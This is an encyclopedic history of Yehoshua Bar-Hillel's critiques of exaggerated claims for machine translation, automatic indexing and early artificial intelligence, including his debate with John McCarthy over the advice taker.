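# Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's criticism of exaggerated claims in artificial intelligence and information retrieval

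## From promoter of machine translation to critic, 1951–1962

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1915–1975) was an Israeli logician and philosopher of language, and the first person to hold a full-time academic post in machine translation, the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. He promoted the field at first, but he is best known for arguing that it could not reach its most ambitious goal, fully automatic high-quality translation, which meant output as good as a qualified human translator's with no human editing. From 1957 he also made related criticisms of early artificial intelligence and of documentation research, as work on storing, indexing and finding scientific literature was then called.

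Bar-Hillel grew up in Berlin, emigrated to Palestine in 1933 and studied at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. He came to translation through logic. In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (1962), he recalled that he came across the work of the Polish logician Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz in 1937, while writing a master's thesis on logical paradoxes, but didn't see its use for computing until fourteen years later. Ajdukiewicz gave every word a category and let the categories cancel, much as terms in fractions do. For example, a name might have the category *n*, and a verb such as "sleeps" the category *n\s*, meaning that it turns a name on its left into a sentence, *s*. When "John" comes before "sleeps", the *n* cancels and leaves *s*, which shows that the string is a sentence. A machine can carry out this procedure without any information about what the words mean.

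The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired Bar-Hillel in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation (MT) and organize a conference. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins quotes his later remark that he "never wrote a program for MT". The field was so small that, by his own reckoning, he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on it when the conference met at MIT in June 1952.

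Even as a promoter of machine translation, Bar-Hillel doubted from the start that it could be fully automated. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), he wrote that accurate, fully automatic translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future because no method let a machine choose among the meanings of an ambiguous word. To do so, a machine would need either the frequencies of word pairs and triples across the whole language, which no linguist had, or a "learning" organ, which engineers had barely begun to build.

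Bar-Hillel promoted a partnership between machine and human. The machine would look up the words and analyse the grammar, and a post-editor who knew the subject and the target language would pick the right meanings and smooth the style. Erwin Reifler, a linguist in Seattle, had abandoned post-editors because they seemed to face too many choices. A German sentence of 25 words with two English renderings for each word gives 2²⁵ combinations, more than 33 million. Bar-Hillel replied by citing a RAND Corporation study by Abraham Kaplan, who found that two words on either side usually reduce a word's ambiguity almost as much as possible, so the editor would only need to glance at the neighbouring words.

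In his opening address to the conference, *Mechanical Translation* (1952), Bar-Hillel asked the audience to imagine translating between two languages they did not understand, using only word lists and rules. A machine would be in the same position, so he concluded that only a "brain-machine partnership" was foreseeable. He also warned of enthusiasts who thought the task easy. But he believed that the post-editor in such a partnership need not know the source language, which would have avoided the shortage of bilingual experts. Hutchins, in *Looking back to 1952*, judges this mistaken because a reviser who wants good quality has to check the original. He also calls Bar-Hillel excessively optimistic at a time when no system had yet produced any output to edit.

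Bar-Hillel returned to Jerusalem in 1953 to teach philosophy at the Hebrew University. That year he repeated that machine translation could not have both high accuracy and full automation (Bar-Hillel 1953). In his most hopeful piece, *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he claimed that a machine could perform a good part, "if not all", of syntactic analysis, and that scientific papers, unlike novels, hardly depend on the reader's imagination or knowledge of the author's life and culture. Even so, *Translation Trouble* in Time presented the article as a catalogue of enormous difficulties.

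### What others were promising

Leon Dostert, a Georgetown University linguist who had set up the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, was a sceptic when he arrived at the 1952 conference, but it made him want to try a small working experiment. Georgetown and IBM showed the result to the press in New York on 7 January 1954. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. One rule reversed word order. The tag 110 on the glossary entry for *mayor* made the program look back for a tag 21, which it found on *gyeneral*, so it printed "major general" instead of "general major".

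Six rules covered every sentence the linguists submitted, and Dostert guessed that scientific literature in general might need a hundred. He conceded that nobody could yet feed a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" computer translation might be achieved in important fields of several languages. The story made the front pages of the major American newspapers, but Hutchins could find only about a dozen of the sixty-odd sentences in the reports of the time.

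Bar-Hillel thought that the demonstration had proved nothing to the few experts but had made machine translation a matter of international prestige. The Soviet Union entered the field at once, and funding grew. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that research worldwide had cost little more than ten thousand dollars in 1952 and employed the equivalent of about three full-time workers. For 1958, he estimated three million dollars and 200 to 250 workers.

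In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a critical report for RAND, Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quotes four forecasts that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made in 1957. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of statements about such programs. When Dreyfus wrote, two years before the deadline, no program played even decent amateur chess, and a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program that Simon helped to write.

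Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many old predictions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates the peak of hype about artificial intelligence to 1956–1973 and counts Simon's 1957 talk as a real instance of it. He also found that later writers often exaggerate the hype. They quote Simon's 1960 statement that machines would within twenty years be capable of any work a man can do, but leave out the surrounding passage, in which Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Marvin Minsky denied making a still more extreme forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970. In a 1972 survey of computer scientists, 42 per cent put human-level machines more than fifty years away.

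Bar-Hillel was attacking claims about machine translation that people really made. One Georgetown team was still promising full automation of Russian–English translation in the near future. But by his own account, most groups had already accepted, some very reluctantly, that full automation would not come soon.

### The argument from background knowledge

Bar-Hillel's criticism, which people associate with the 1960s, began in the late 1950s. In October and November 1958 he visited almost all the major American research groups, and he presented his conclusions to the US Office of Naval Research in *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, dated 15 February 1959. He stressed the "unreasonableness" of aiming for full automation with high quality. He gave his reason in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*. The version that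 became famous, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, followed in 1960.

Bar-Hillel's argument rests on an example in which a child called John has been looking for his toy box and finds it. The text then says, "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the second without noticing that there was a choice, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Neither the dictionary nor the grammar of English contains this background knowledge, which is about the world rather than the language.

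The usual answer at the time was to give the machine more context. Warren Weaver, the Rockefeller Foundation official whose 1949 memorandum had started the field, argued that anyone who sees enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can work out its meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that this was true of intelligent readers, who bring knowledge to the surrounding text, but Weaver had applied the point to machines, which bring none. A second pair of sentences illustrates the problem. A program that takes the nearby word "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means the writing instrument will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly, even though both sentences contain the same words.

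Bar-Hillel reported that his colleagues always responded first by asking why the machine could not be given this knowledge. He replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all. He allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to do so in the same circumstances as a person.

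The pen sentence shows that a translator uses knowledge the text does not contain. The claim that no "existing or imaginable" program could resolve the ambiguity is weaker, because it rests on the absence of a good proposal in 1960, which does not rule out a later one. Sergei Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, accepted every premise, including the impossibility of a complete store of world knowledge, but kept building translation systems around partial stores because he thought an incomplete model of the world could be useful.

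Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He thought it enough that they sometimes occur, since anyone who promised a human translator's quality would then need a post-editor. But in the main survey he said that he was comparing averages, and that qualified translators make mistakes too. If so, the frequency of such sentences matters a good deal.

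His explanation of why progress looked better than it was is more convincing. A program that cuts the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from a few tens of thousands to eighty seems to have nearly finished. But about eighty renderings remain when four words still have three each, and he estimated that existing methods left five or six of the twenty words unsettled. He borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that the remaining work is small. He wrote that the last fifth would take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and that a few per cent would never be completed.

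Some groups proposed to close the gap by printing the most frequent meaning and accepting a few errors. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous, because the output would read smoothly and nothing would warn the reader which sentences were wrong. He preferred rough text that offered the editor alternatives, and he did not want the machine to choose by frequency alone, even if the frequencies were reliable. His view had changed greatly since 1951, when he saw missing frequencies as a large part of the obstacle. He had also lost faith in mechanical syntax, and now called full automation illusory even for syntax.

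Anthony Oettinger (1963) of Harvard, who had built an early mechanical dictionary, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for the original idea.

### The sum against demonstrations

Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, put the case to general readers in the *Times Literary Supplement* of 20 April. His new example was "slow neutrons and protons". Someone translating this into French has to decide whether the protons are slow too, because the adjective follows "neutrons" on one reading and "protons" on the other. A physicist will usually know from the subject, while a machine can only apply a fixed rule that will often be wrong. The example is typical of scientific prose, which he had expected in 1954 to be manageable.

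Bar-Hillel expected the United States or the Soviet Union to stage another demonstration that year, perhaps the automatic translation of a whole article in chemistry or electronics. Newspapers would print a page of the original beside its "translation", and few readers would be able to judge the quality. They might take it for another Sputnik. "They will be badly deceived," he wrote, and he offered a calculation to protect them, though he admitted it was very rough.

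Bar-Hillel compared the cost of human and machine translation for a page of a Russian scientific article read by a hundred scientists. A good translator needed up to two hours and charged about £2, while a machine took about a minute and cost about the same. Each scientist would spend six minutes reading the human translation, for a total of ten hours worth £10. The machine translation would take each of them twelve minutes, for a total of twenty hours worth £20. Using the machine would therefore save up to two hours of the translator's time but add ten hours of reading, raising the total cost from £12 to £22. A faster computer that charged £1 would reduce that only to £21. His assumption that machine output took twice as long to read favored the machine, since one report found that it took about four times as long as a human translation.

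The result depends heavily on the assumption of a hundred readers. On his figures each reader loses six minutes, so the two hours saved on translation offset the losses of twenty readers. If only five specialists want to see a page, machine translation saves time overall, though it still doesn't save money if both translations are priced the same. The calculation is most useful for showing what to count: the result depends almost entirely on the quality of the text and hardly at all on the speed of output, which is what demonstrations show.

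He still recommended combining machines with human post-editors, though he had become less confident in that too. In 1960 he had thought commercial centres of this kind had a serious chance of opening within a few years. Two years later he wrote that no such combination was economically feasible, or likely to be soon unless researchers put much more thought into the division of labour and less into full automation. He dismissed hopes for translation by machines that learn as premature at best, and gave a separate lecture on the subject the same year. A US government advisory committee, ALPAC, reached a similarly discouraging verdict on machine translation in 1966, and Bar-Hillel reconsidered the matter in *Some reflections on the present outlook for high-quality machine translation* (1971).

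Bar-Hillel included himself among those whose hopes had proved largely unrealizable, calling them hopes "which many of us had a decade ago". His papers from 1951 to 1953 were more guarded than that suggests, at least about full automation, but he had been too hopeful about mechanical grammar and about an editor who could work without the source language.

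## The case against automatic indexing and abstracting, 1957–1965

Bar-Hillel criticized documentation research before he published his best-known attack on machine translation. The field's problem was that scientists were publishing more than their colleagues could read, and finding out what was already known had become expensive. In 1954 Clyde Williams, president of the Battelle Memorial Institute, a contract research organization, cited an estimate that literature searching could absorb a third of the cost of an investigation, though he thought that was probably the extreme. Libraries relied on indexers, who read each new document and assigned it a few terms, called its index set, so that people could later ask for everything filed under those terms. By the mid-1950s several groups wanted machines to do the searching, and some hoped that machines would eventually read and index the documents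 too.

### Slogans in place of theory

Bar-Hillel (1957), in *A Logician's Reaction to Recent Theorizing on Information Search Systems*, complained that people unhappy with existing search methods were "going to the fundamentals" with fashionable slogans that appealed only until someone looked at how vague they were. His examples were the catchwords "semantic" and "structure", appeals to Boolean algebra and symbolic logic, and the maxim that retrieval systems should deal with concepts instead of words. But a system that codes "concepts" still stores and compares strings of symbols, and someone still has to decide which strings belong to which document.

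Bar-Hillel's complaint about Boolean algebra also had substance. Boolean algebra is an algebra of classes, in which any two classes have an intersection (whatever belongs to both) and a union (whatever belongs to either). Writers on retrieval applied it to the terms on an indexer's list. Klingbiel (1962), in *Language Oriented Retrieval Systems*, a study for the Armed Services Technical Information Agency (ASTIA), thought that almost every documentalist who tried this had made a mistake, and he knew of no one but Bar-Hillel who had pointed it out. He argued that the operations make sense only for classes, and that a list of terms is not a list of classes. The algebra also requires the union of two terms on the list to be a term on the list, and Klingbiel noted that it is not. The collection of all possible *sets* of terms does form a Boolean algebra, but he found that almost nothing of consequence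 for searching followed from this. He called Bar-Hillel's 1957 article required reading for anyone doing serious work on retrieval.

*American Documentation* printed two replies in the same issue as Bar-Hillel's article. One was by Calvin Mooers, who had developed mathematical theories of retrieval. The other was by the Center for Documentation and Communication Research at Western Reserve University in Cleveland, which rewrote abstracts in a standardized grammar and then encoded them "semantically" for a searching machine. The Center protested that it had never suggested doing away with older bibliographical services. It said most of these would serve adequately "in limited spheres for a long time to come", and that the new systems would more often supplement them than replace them. This was a modest claim about the machines' purpose, and it did not settle whether the theory behind them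 was meaningful.

Librarians who would have to buy the machines had reason to welcome the article. Foster Mohrhardt, director of the US Department of Agriculture Library, told a meeting of chemists in September 1957 that it had cleared the air. His *Critique on Developments in the Mechanization of Information Systems*, printed the following year, quoted the passage on slogans and listed what a library needed to know before buying a machine: what conversion would cost, whether the new system fully replaced the old one, how many staff it required, and whether the equipment was on sale or still experimental. He could rarely find such figures. He also thought some verbal reports had unintentionally misled people, citing the general belief that usable machine translation was only a short time away. He found the Center's reply reassuring.

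### The push-button library

Bar-Hillel made a more systematic case in *The Mechanization of Literature Searching*, a paper he gave in November 1958 at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London. He considered the ideal of a scientist pressing a button and receiving every relevant document and no others. He argued that no machine could achieve this, however well engineered, because relevance is a matter of degree and depends on the user. For example, a paper on the corrosion of ships' propellers might be just what one metallurgist needs, of marginal interest to another, and useless to a third who read it last year. All three might submit the same request, so no single set of documents could be the correct answer to it.

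One way to do without an indexer would be to have a machine search the full text of every document. Victor Yngve, who led the translation research at MIT, argued in *The Feasibility of Machine Searching of English Texts* (1958) that the search problem resembled machine translation closely enough to make direct searching of English a possible long-term goal. He began with a toy language whose sentences each consist of a single English term, and used its grammar to record which terms are more general than others. Bar-Hillel rejected the analogy and insisted that scanning a text is different from reading it with understanding. A machine can find every occurrence of "propeller" without being able to tell whether a paper contains anything useful about propellers. This objection relied on the same gap in background knowledge that he thought ruled out high-quality machine translation.

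Bar-Hillel did not object to mechanizing the next stage, searching. Once people have assigned index terms to each document, a machine can select all the documents whose terms satisfy a combination such as "engines *and* (aviation *or* transportation)". This requires only matching, and ASTIA was soon doing it on a large scale. Klingbiel describes one search in which a machine used 11 terms to select 64 documents from about 40,000. Of those 64, 43 were pertinent, but these figures do not show how many pertinent documents the machine missed.

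Bar-Hillel also took retrieval engineering seriously at the International Conference on Scientific Information, held in Washington that same month. The published *Summary of Discussion* lists him with Mortimer Taube and Robert Hayes, both prominent in the field, as holding that this engineering, including the organization of the file, was vital and a major intellectual challenge.

Bar-Hillel denied that machines could take over the work that comes before selection. Note-taking, reviewing, abstracting and indexing all require someone to understand a document and judge what matters in it. He said that machines would not "ever" do these things, but explained that he meant the next two or three decades. Counted from 1958, his forecast runs to some point between 1978 and 1988, which makes it much easier to check than a claim about what machines can do in principle.

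### Luhn's extracts and a rejected scheme

Hans Peter Luhn, an engineer at IBM, was already trying to mechanize abstracting and indexing. He thought machines would bring little benefit if they only sped up classification schemes devised for people, and he wanted to replace most of those schemes with mechanical routines based on elementary reasoning. In *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958), he described a program that counts how often each word appears in an article, sets aside the very common and very rare words, and looks for clusters of the remaining words, which it treats as significant. A cluster's score is the square of the number of significant words in it, divided by its total length in words, so a seven-word cluster with four significant words scores 16/7, or about 2.3. Each sentence takes the score of its best cluster, and the program prints the highest-scoring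 sentences as an "auto-abstract".

Bar-Hillel preferred to call the output an auto-extract, since the program only copies sentences. His main objection was that people called the results encouraging without saying what would have counted as discouraging, and that nobody had tested whether such extracts were worth having. The objection seems right, and it did not depend on his pessimism about machines. An extract consists of sentences from the article that contain many of its main words, so it is bound to look somewhat like a summary. To show that it is useful, someone would have to compare it with simple alternatives, such as the title and first paragraph, and see whether it helps readers make better decisions about what to read in full.

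Bar-Hillel was willing to help advocates of automatic indexing by designing a scheme himself. The machine would divide each word's frequency in the document by its average frequency in the language, rank the words by that ratio, and use the top few as the index set. The following figures, for a paper on how the common cold spreads among volunteers in Wiltshire, are invented.

| Word | Uses per 1,000 words in the paper | Average uses per 1,000 words of English | Ratio |
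|---|---|---|---|
| Wiltshire | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| mucus | 1 | 0.002 | 500 |
| nasal | 2 | 0.005 | 400 |
| cold | 5 | 0.2 | 25 |
| common | 4 | 0.2 | 20 |
| the | 60 | 60 | 1 |

The scheme ranks "the" last without anyone having to list words to ignore, and "nasal" and "mucus" are reasonable index terms. But Bar-Hillel rejected it because it misses informative pairs of common words. "Common" and "cold" each have low ratios, while the phrase "common cold" states the paper's subject. If the machine keeps only the top three words, someone looking for research on the common cold will not find this paper under either word. Ranking pairs as well as single words would fix this example, but the machine would then need the average frequency of every pair in the language. Bar-Hillel had found that kind of information missing when he surveyed translation in 1951.

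He added that failure on even 10 per cent of documents would disqualify such a scheme. A searcher cannot tell which documents the machine has indexed badly, and may never find them. ASTIA held about 200,000 documents at the time, so a 10 per cent failure rate would have affected about 20,000. Whether the standard was fair depends on how often human indexers fail, so he also needed a figure for their failure rate.

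By the mid-1960s, H. P. Edmundson, Ronald Wyllys and others had nevertheless developed relative-frequency techniques of this general kind, forerunners of the term weighting that later search systems used.

### Early tests of ranking and full-text search

The first experiments came from Ramo-Wooldridge, an aerospace and electronics company in Los Angeles. Maron, Kuhns and Ray (1959), in *Probabilistic Indexing*, agreed with much of what Bar-Hillel had said. They wrote that the central problem was meaning rather than the size of the collection, and that no machine could read a document and judge its relevance, at least for the immediate future. They also distinguished what a user needs from what the user asks for, since people with different needs may submit the same request and the library receives only the request. But they concluded that a machine could estimate how likely each document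 was to satisfy the user and list the most likely ones first.

To do this, they replaced yes-or-no index terms with weights from 1/8 to 8/8 for how well each term fits a document. A theorem of probability due to Thomas Bayes then gives each document a relevance number, proportional to

P(document) × w(request),

where the first factor is how likely users are to want the document in general and the second is how strongly the requested terms apply to it. Suppose that one article has the term "engines" at 8/8 and another has it at 4/8. If users want both equally often, the first gets twice the relevance number of the second. If they want the second three times as often, it moves ahead, by 1.5 to 1.

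The test library consisted of 110 short articles on the physical sciences from *Science News Letter*, a weekly magazine. The researchers read them, listed 577 keywords, sorted these into 47 index terms, and assigned the weights by hand. They then picked 34 articles at random and wrote 40 questions that those articles answered. Five technical employees each turned eight questions into requests. One question, about turbojet engines for commercial air travel, became "transportation *and* (aerodynamics and aviation *or* engines)".

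The 40 requests retrieved 379 documents, counting repeats, and 27 of the requests retrieved the article on which the question was based. Someone reading each list in random order until that article turned up would have read about 235 documents in total, compared with 181 if the lists were in order of relevance number. Users who read only documents with a relevance number above 0.5 would have read 225 of the 379 and found 25 of the 27 articles. The relevance numbers also agreed with human judgment. For eight of the requests, evaluators sorted the 69 retrieved documents into five grades, and the average relevance number fell steadily from 0.81 for "very relevant" to 0.18 for "irrelevant".

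Maron and colleagues also had the machine widen each request by adding, for each term, the term most closely associated with it in the collection. This raised the number of answers found from 27 to as many as 33. With the best of their three measures of association, it also raised the number of documents retrieved to 661, or about 16 per request. That was 15 per cent of the library, too large a share for a collection of ASTIA's size. Cutting the lists off at 0.5 reduced the total to 446 and lost only one answer.

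The experiment is a good reply to Bar-Hillel's argument about relevance. He was right that no machine could deliver exactly the relevant documents, but a ranked list still saves reading, and it treats relevance as a matter of degree, as he did. The experiment doesn't address his claim about indexing, because people chose all the terms and weights. It was also an easy test. The researchers had picked the magazine partly because non-experts could index it, wrote every question from an article they knew was in the library, and had no practical way to count the other relevant articles that a request missed.

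The study provides some evidence about human indexers. The researchers blamed poor indexing for three of the seven answers that the widened requests still missed, and called it "a fact of life" for all libraries. That is three failures in 40 requests, or 7.5 per cent, in a small library of clearly written articles. The sample is tiny, but a human indexer might well have come close to failing the standard that Bar-Hillel set for machines.

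Don Swanson, who worked for the same company, tested something nearer to what Bar-Hillel had dismissed as scanning. In *Searching Natural Language Text by Computer* (1960), he put 50 questions to a library of 100 articles on nuclear physics and found that searching the text itself worked better than using a conventional subject index. The search still relied on human understanding, because people had to think of the words and phrases to search for, but the person with the question now supplied it instead of an indexer, who has to guess what readers will ask. This result does not refute Bar-Hillel's distinction between scanning and reading, but the distinction matters less in practice than he supposed if scanning can outperform an index made by people who did read the documents.

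### Replies to the later papers

Bar-Hillel extended his criticism in a 1960 report for the US Office of Naval Research, *Some Theoretical Aspects of the Mechanization of Literature Searching*, and collected his essays on the subject in *Language and Information* (1964). Klingbiel, who admired Bar-Hillel's 1957 article, thought that the 1960 report went "much too far in a negative direction" and that some of its criticisms were invalid. They disagreed mainly about lattices, a kind of mathematical ordering that Mooers and others had used to describe retrieval. Both found faults in the existing papers on lattices, but Bar-Hillel concluded that the concepts were useless, while Klingbiel thought they could guide a search when no document has all the requested terms. For example, a request with six terms has 64 possible subsets, including the empty one. If three of the terms are essential, only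 the eight subsets containing all three are worth considering, and the lattice shows in what order to relax the request.

Klingbiel wrote that defence in May 1960. When he published the whole study in February 1962, he added a prologue saying that he was no longer enamoured of the lattice model. He had learned one new fact from it, which he could have explained without lattice theory. He now thought that every mathematical model of retrieval he had seen lacked predictive content, and that a model that only describes is "a scientific bauble". Klingbiel, one of Bar-Hillel's better-informed critics, now agreed with him on this point, though events rather than Bar-Hillel's arguments may have persuaded him.

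Ron Manly made the most direct attack in *Detailed Discussion of Bar-Hillel's "Theoretical Aspects of the Mechanization of Literature Searching"* (1964). He charged that Bar-Hillel tended to call "impossible" or "unfeasible" almost anything that could not be done immediately, which is a poor way to evaluate research. The charge is not quite fair, because Bar-Hillel had explained at Teddington that he was talking about two or three decades. But he wrote "ever" when he meant thirty years, so he could hardly complain if readers missed the qualification. A research programme may also be well worth funding even if it takes that long.

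Bar-Hillel doubted that machines could do complex documentation work more cheaply than people. Manly also disputed this, seeing no reason why machine processing should always cost more than human processing. This is a good answer to the claim that machines will always be too expensive, but it is much weaker against a forecast with a time limit, because it does not indicate when machines will become cheaper. Finally, Manly offered a "proof" that machines are capable of fully automatic, high-quality indexing, extracting and abstracting, as a counter to Bar-Hillel's demonstration about translation. Even a sound proof of that kind would establish only that a suitable program could exist, whereas Bar-Hillel's complaint was that nobody knew how to write one.

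In the US National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Indexing* (1965), Mary Elizabeth Stevens reviewed work up to February 1964. She rejected Luhn's term "auto-indexing" in favour of "automatic indexing", citing Bar-Hillel's reasons, but she did not share his verdict. She concluded that indexes made from words extracted from the text were already practical for many purposes, and that experiments in which machines assigned documents to subject categories showed promise.

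The practical successes were simple. The best known was the keyword-in-context index, another of Luhn's projects, which lists each title under every significant word in it. Andreas Crestadoro, a British librarian, had proposed much the same thing in 1856, and a machine can produce such an index without judging what a paper is about. This is consistent with Bar-Hillel's claim that machines could not do an indexer's job. But his standard was higher than many users needed, because a crude index that appears promptly can be more useful than a good one that nobody has time to make.

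In her survey for the National Bureau of Standards, Stevens also took up the question of evaluation, which Bar-Hillel's 10 per cent standard had left open. She considered it a major problem, partly because there was evidence that human indexers disagree about the same document. If two competent indexers choose different terms, a machine that differs from either of them has not necessarily made a mistake. Researchers therefore needed a better measure than agreement with an indexer before they could settle how well machines were doing.

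## The case against claims made for artificial intelligence, 1958–1967

At the Teddington symposium in November 1958, where he spoke on literature searching, Bar-Hillel also attacked a proposal by John McCarthy, the MIT mathematician who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" three years earlier. McCarthy pointed out that no program could yet manage the simple verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do, and he wanted to start there. Most of his colleagues wanted machines to do things that people find hard, such as playing chess or proving theorems.

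### The advice taker

McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the advice taker, which would reason by logic from facts that people told it. People could change its behavior by telling it something new, without knowing how it worked inside. By his definition, a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and already knows. His long-term aim was a program that learned from experience as well as people do. He thought a program could learn something by itself only if it could also be taught it.

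McCarthy's example was a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. He listed sixteen premises for the machine. Some give locations, such as *at(desk, home)*, *at(car, home)* and *at(airport, county)*. Others are general. The home is "walkable", for instance, and a person at one place in a walkable region can walk to any other place in it. A similar rule covers driving, and the county is "drivable". The relation "at" is also transitive, so if the man is at the desk and the desk is at home, he is at home.

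From these premises the machine is supposed to draw eight conclusions. The man can walk from the desk to the car, which would put him at the car. He can then drive to the airport, which would put him at the airport. Walking and then driving is therefore a plan that gets him what he wants. Under the last premise, the machine must carry out the first action of any such plan, so the eighth conclusion is a command, *do(go(desk, car, walking))*.

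In *Discussion of the Paper*, the printed record of the debate that followed, Bar-Hillel began by saying that the proposal belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which I. J. Good had recently suggested founding. He took "at" to mean something like "right next to", and objected that this relation is not transitive. If it were, everything would be next to everything else. He also did not think that "Walk from your desk to your car!" followed from the premises, since a taxi might be cheaper or the man might cancel his flight. The example also left out time, although the right decision depends on when the man has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast his car goes. Bar-Hillel thought that a sound version of the argument would be many orders of magnitude more complex.

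Bar-Hillel said the decisive question was how a machine, even if it somehow had countless millions of facts in its memory, would pick out the few relevant ones it needed as premises. McCarthy had left this question for another paper, a postponement Bar-Hillel called "quite right for a half-baked idea".

This criticism was a little unfair, because McCarthy had sketched a method. The machine would look for facts filed under the goal of being at the airport, then under being anywhere, and finally under wanting anything at all. It would find the rules about walking and driving at the second stage. But the method works only if someone has already filed the right facts in the right places, and McCarthy admitted that he had no complete answer. Bar-Hillel had still identified the most important part of the proposal, since McCarthy himself wrote that any intelligence in the program would lie in the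 procedures that chose the premises, not in the deduction.

Oliver Selfridge, who worked on pattern recognition, criticized both McCarthy and Bar-Hillel for taking deductive logic too seriously. He said he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises. In his view, the important question was whether McCarthy could keep changing the program until it worked. Bar-Hillel replied that this was beside the point if the advice taker was meant to reason faultlessly. Selfridge answered that he was defending only McCarthy, not his program.

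Bar-Hillel then restated his objection more strongly. People often fail to find the relevant premises, and he saw no reason why machines should manage what people find difficult. This is a poor argument, since computers already did calculations that people found difficult, as he acknowledged four years later. He also doubted that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones. In McCarthy's copy of the discussion, Bar-Hillel called this 10¹⁰ orders of magnitude harder than the problem Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tackled with their program for proving theorems in logic. Taken literally, that is a factor of one followed by ten billion zeros, so he can hardly have meant it as an estimate. A useful program would only have to find enough of the relevant facts most of the time, rather than sort every fact in the universe.

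### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy agreed that his paper rested on unstated philosophical assumptions. He said that anyone who programs a computer to learn from experience builds a theory of knowledge into it, but that philosophers' theories of knowledge were less clear than programming. He hoped that programs able to reason about the world would eventually make the theory of knowledge a branch of applied mathematics. Bar-Hillel, who admitted to some caricature, had also accused him of assuming that a machine could do difficult things if someone specified its program carelessly enough. McCarthy couldn't find this in his paper and supposed that Bar-Hillel was thinking of a different one. He used "at" to mean the relation between a place and a smaller place within it, whatever the English word means. This objection fails because that relation is transitive.

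McCarthy had written that a machine as competent as a person at finding its way around would already have nearly all the premises in memory. Bar-Hillel asked what this meant beyond the obvious point that a machine needs human knowledge to behave like a human. McCarthy explained that he wanted to rule out cheating, such as a programmer storing the sentence "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". A county with *n* known places has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of places, so a county with a thousand would need 499,500 such sentences, and people clearly don't remember them all. The machine should have to work from general facts, as people do. This answered the question about memory, which McCarthy took to be Bar-Hillel's major point, but McCarthy didn't say how the machine would select the relevant facts.

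McCarthy treated the remaining criticisms as complaints that the model was unrealistic, which he had never denied. He meant the example to help people think about kinds of reasoning, not to serve as a practical problem. He left out time on purpose because he thought a proper treatment would need the theory of the real numbers, which mathematicians developed only in the nineteenth century and which could hardly be part of common sense. He intended the logic to be faultless, though nobody could guarantee the premises. He had not oversimplified so far as to let anyone "deduce one's way to the airport", and the machine was only supposed to conclude that it should walk to the car.

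The taxi objection reveals a fault in a premise rather than in the logic. Given the last premise, the command to walk to the car does follow. But that premise makes the machine start on any plan that would work, even when a better one is available. If the machine also had facts about taxis, it would deduce a second command, to call one.

McCarthy accepted that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he thought the conceptual difficulties already appeared in the simple case and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity later. Bar-Hillel disagreed. He thought the gap between the simple case and a sound argument was so large that he was not convinced anyone had taken even the first step toward closing it.

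Bar-Hillel asked which facts bear on a problem. His question is related to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, but is broader. The frame problem concerns what stays the same when something changes. Suppose that three blocks, A, B and C, lie on a table, and a machine plans to build a tower by putting B on C and then A on B. Before the second move it has to infer that A is still on the table, which ordinary logic does not allow unless someone states that moving B leaves A where it was. Bar-Hillel did not raise this problem, but he was right that formalizing everyday reasoning would be far harder than the airport example suggested. McCarthy was right that a serious conceptual difficulty can appear in a very simple case, but wrong to expect that the rest would then be easy.

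Bar-Hillel said he objected mainly to the claim of being well on the way to a solution, which he called a gross exaggeration. McCarthy's printed paper contains no such claim. McCarthy warned that people might not realize how far the field was from programs that learn like humans, and he planned to work out the methods for finding premises before anyone started programming.

### Why machines would not learn to translate

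In 1958 Bar-Hillel said he had little quarrel with McCarthy's general programme. He was much harsher in July 1962, when he lectured at a NATO summer school in Venice on why machines won't learn to translate well. Some people had accepted that a computer following fixed rules would never produce good translations, but hoped that one able to learn could improve its rules with experience. Bar-Hillel had mentioned this possibility in earlier papers without judging it. After two years of reading the literature on artificial intelligence, he concluded that learning wouldn't help much either, at least in machines "as we know them today or foresee them according to known principles".

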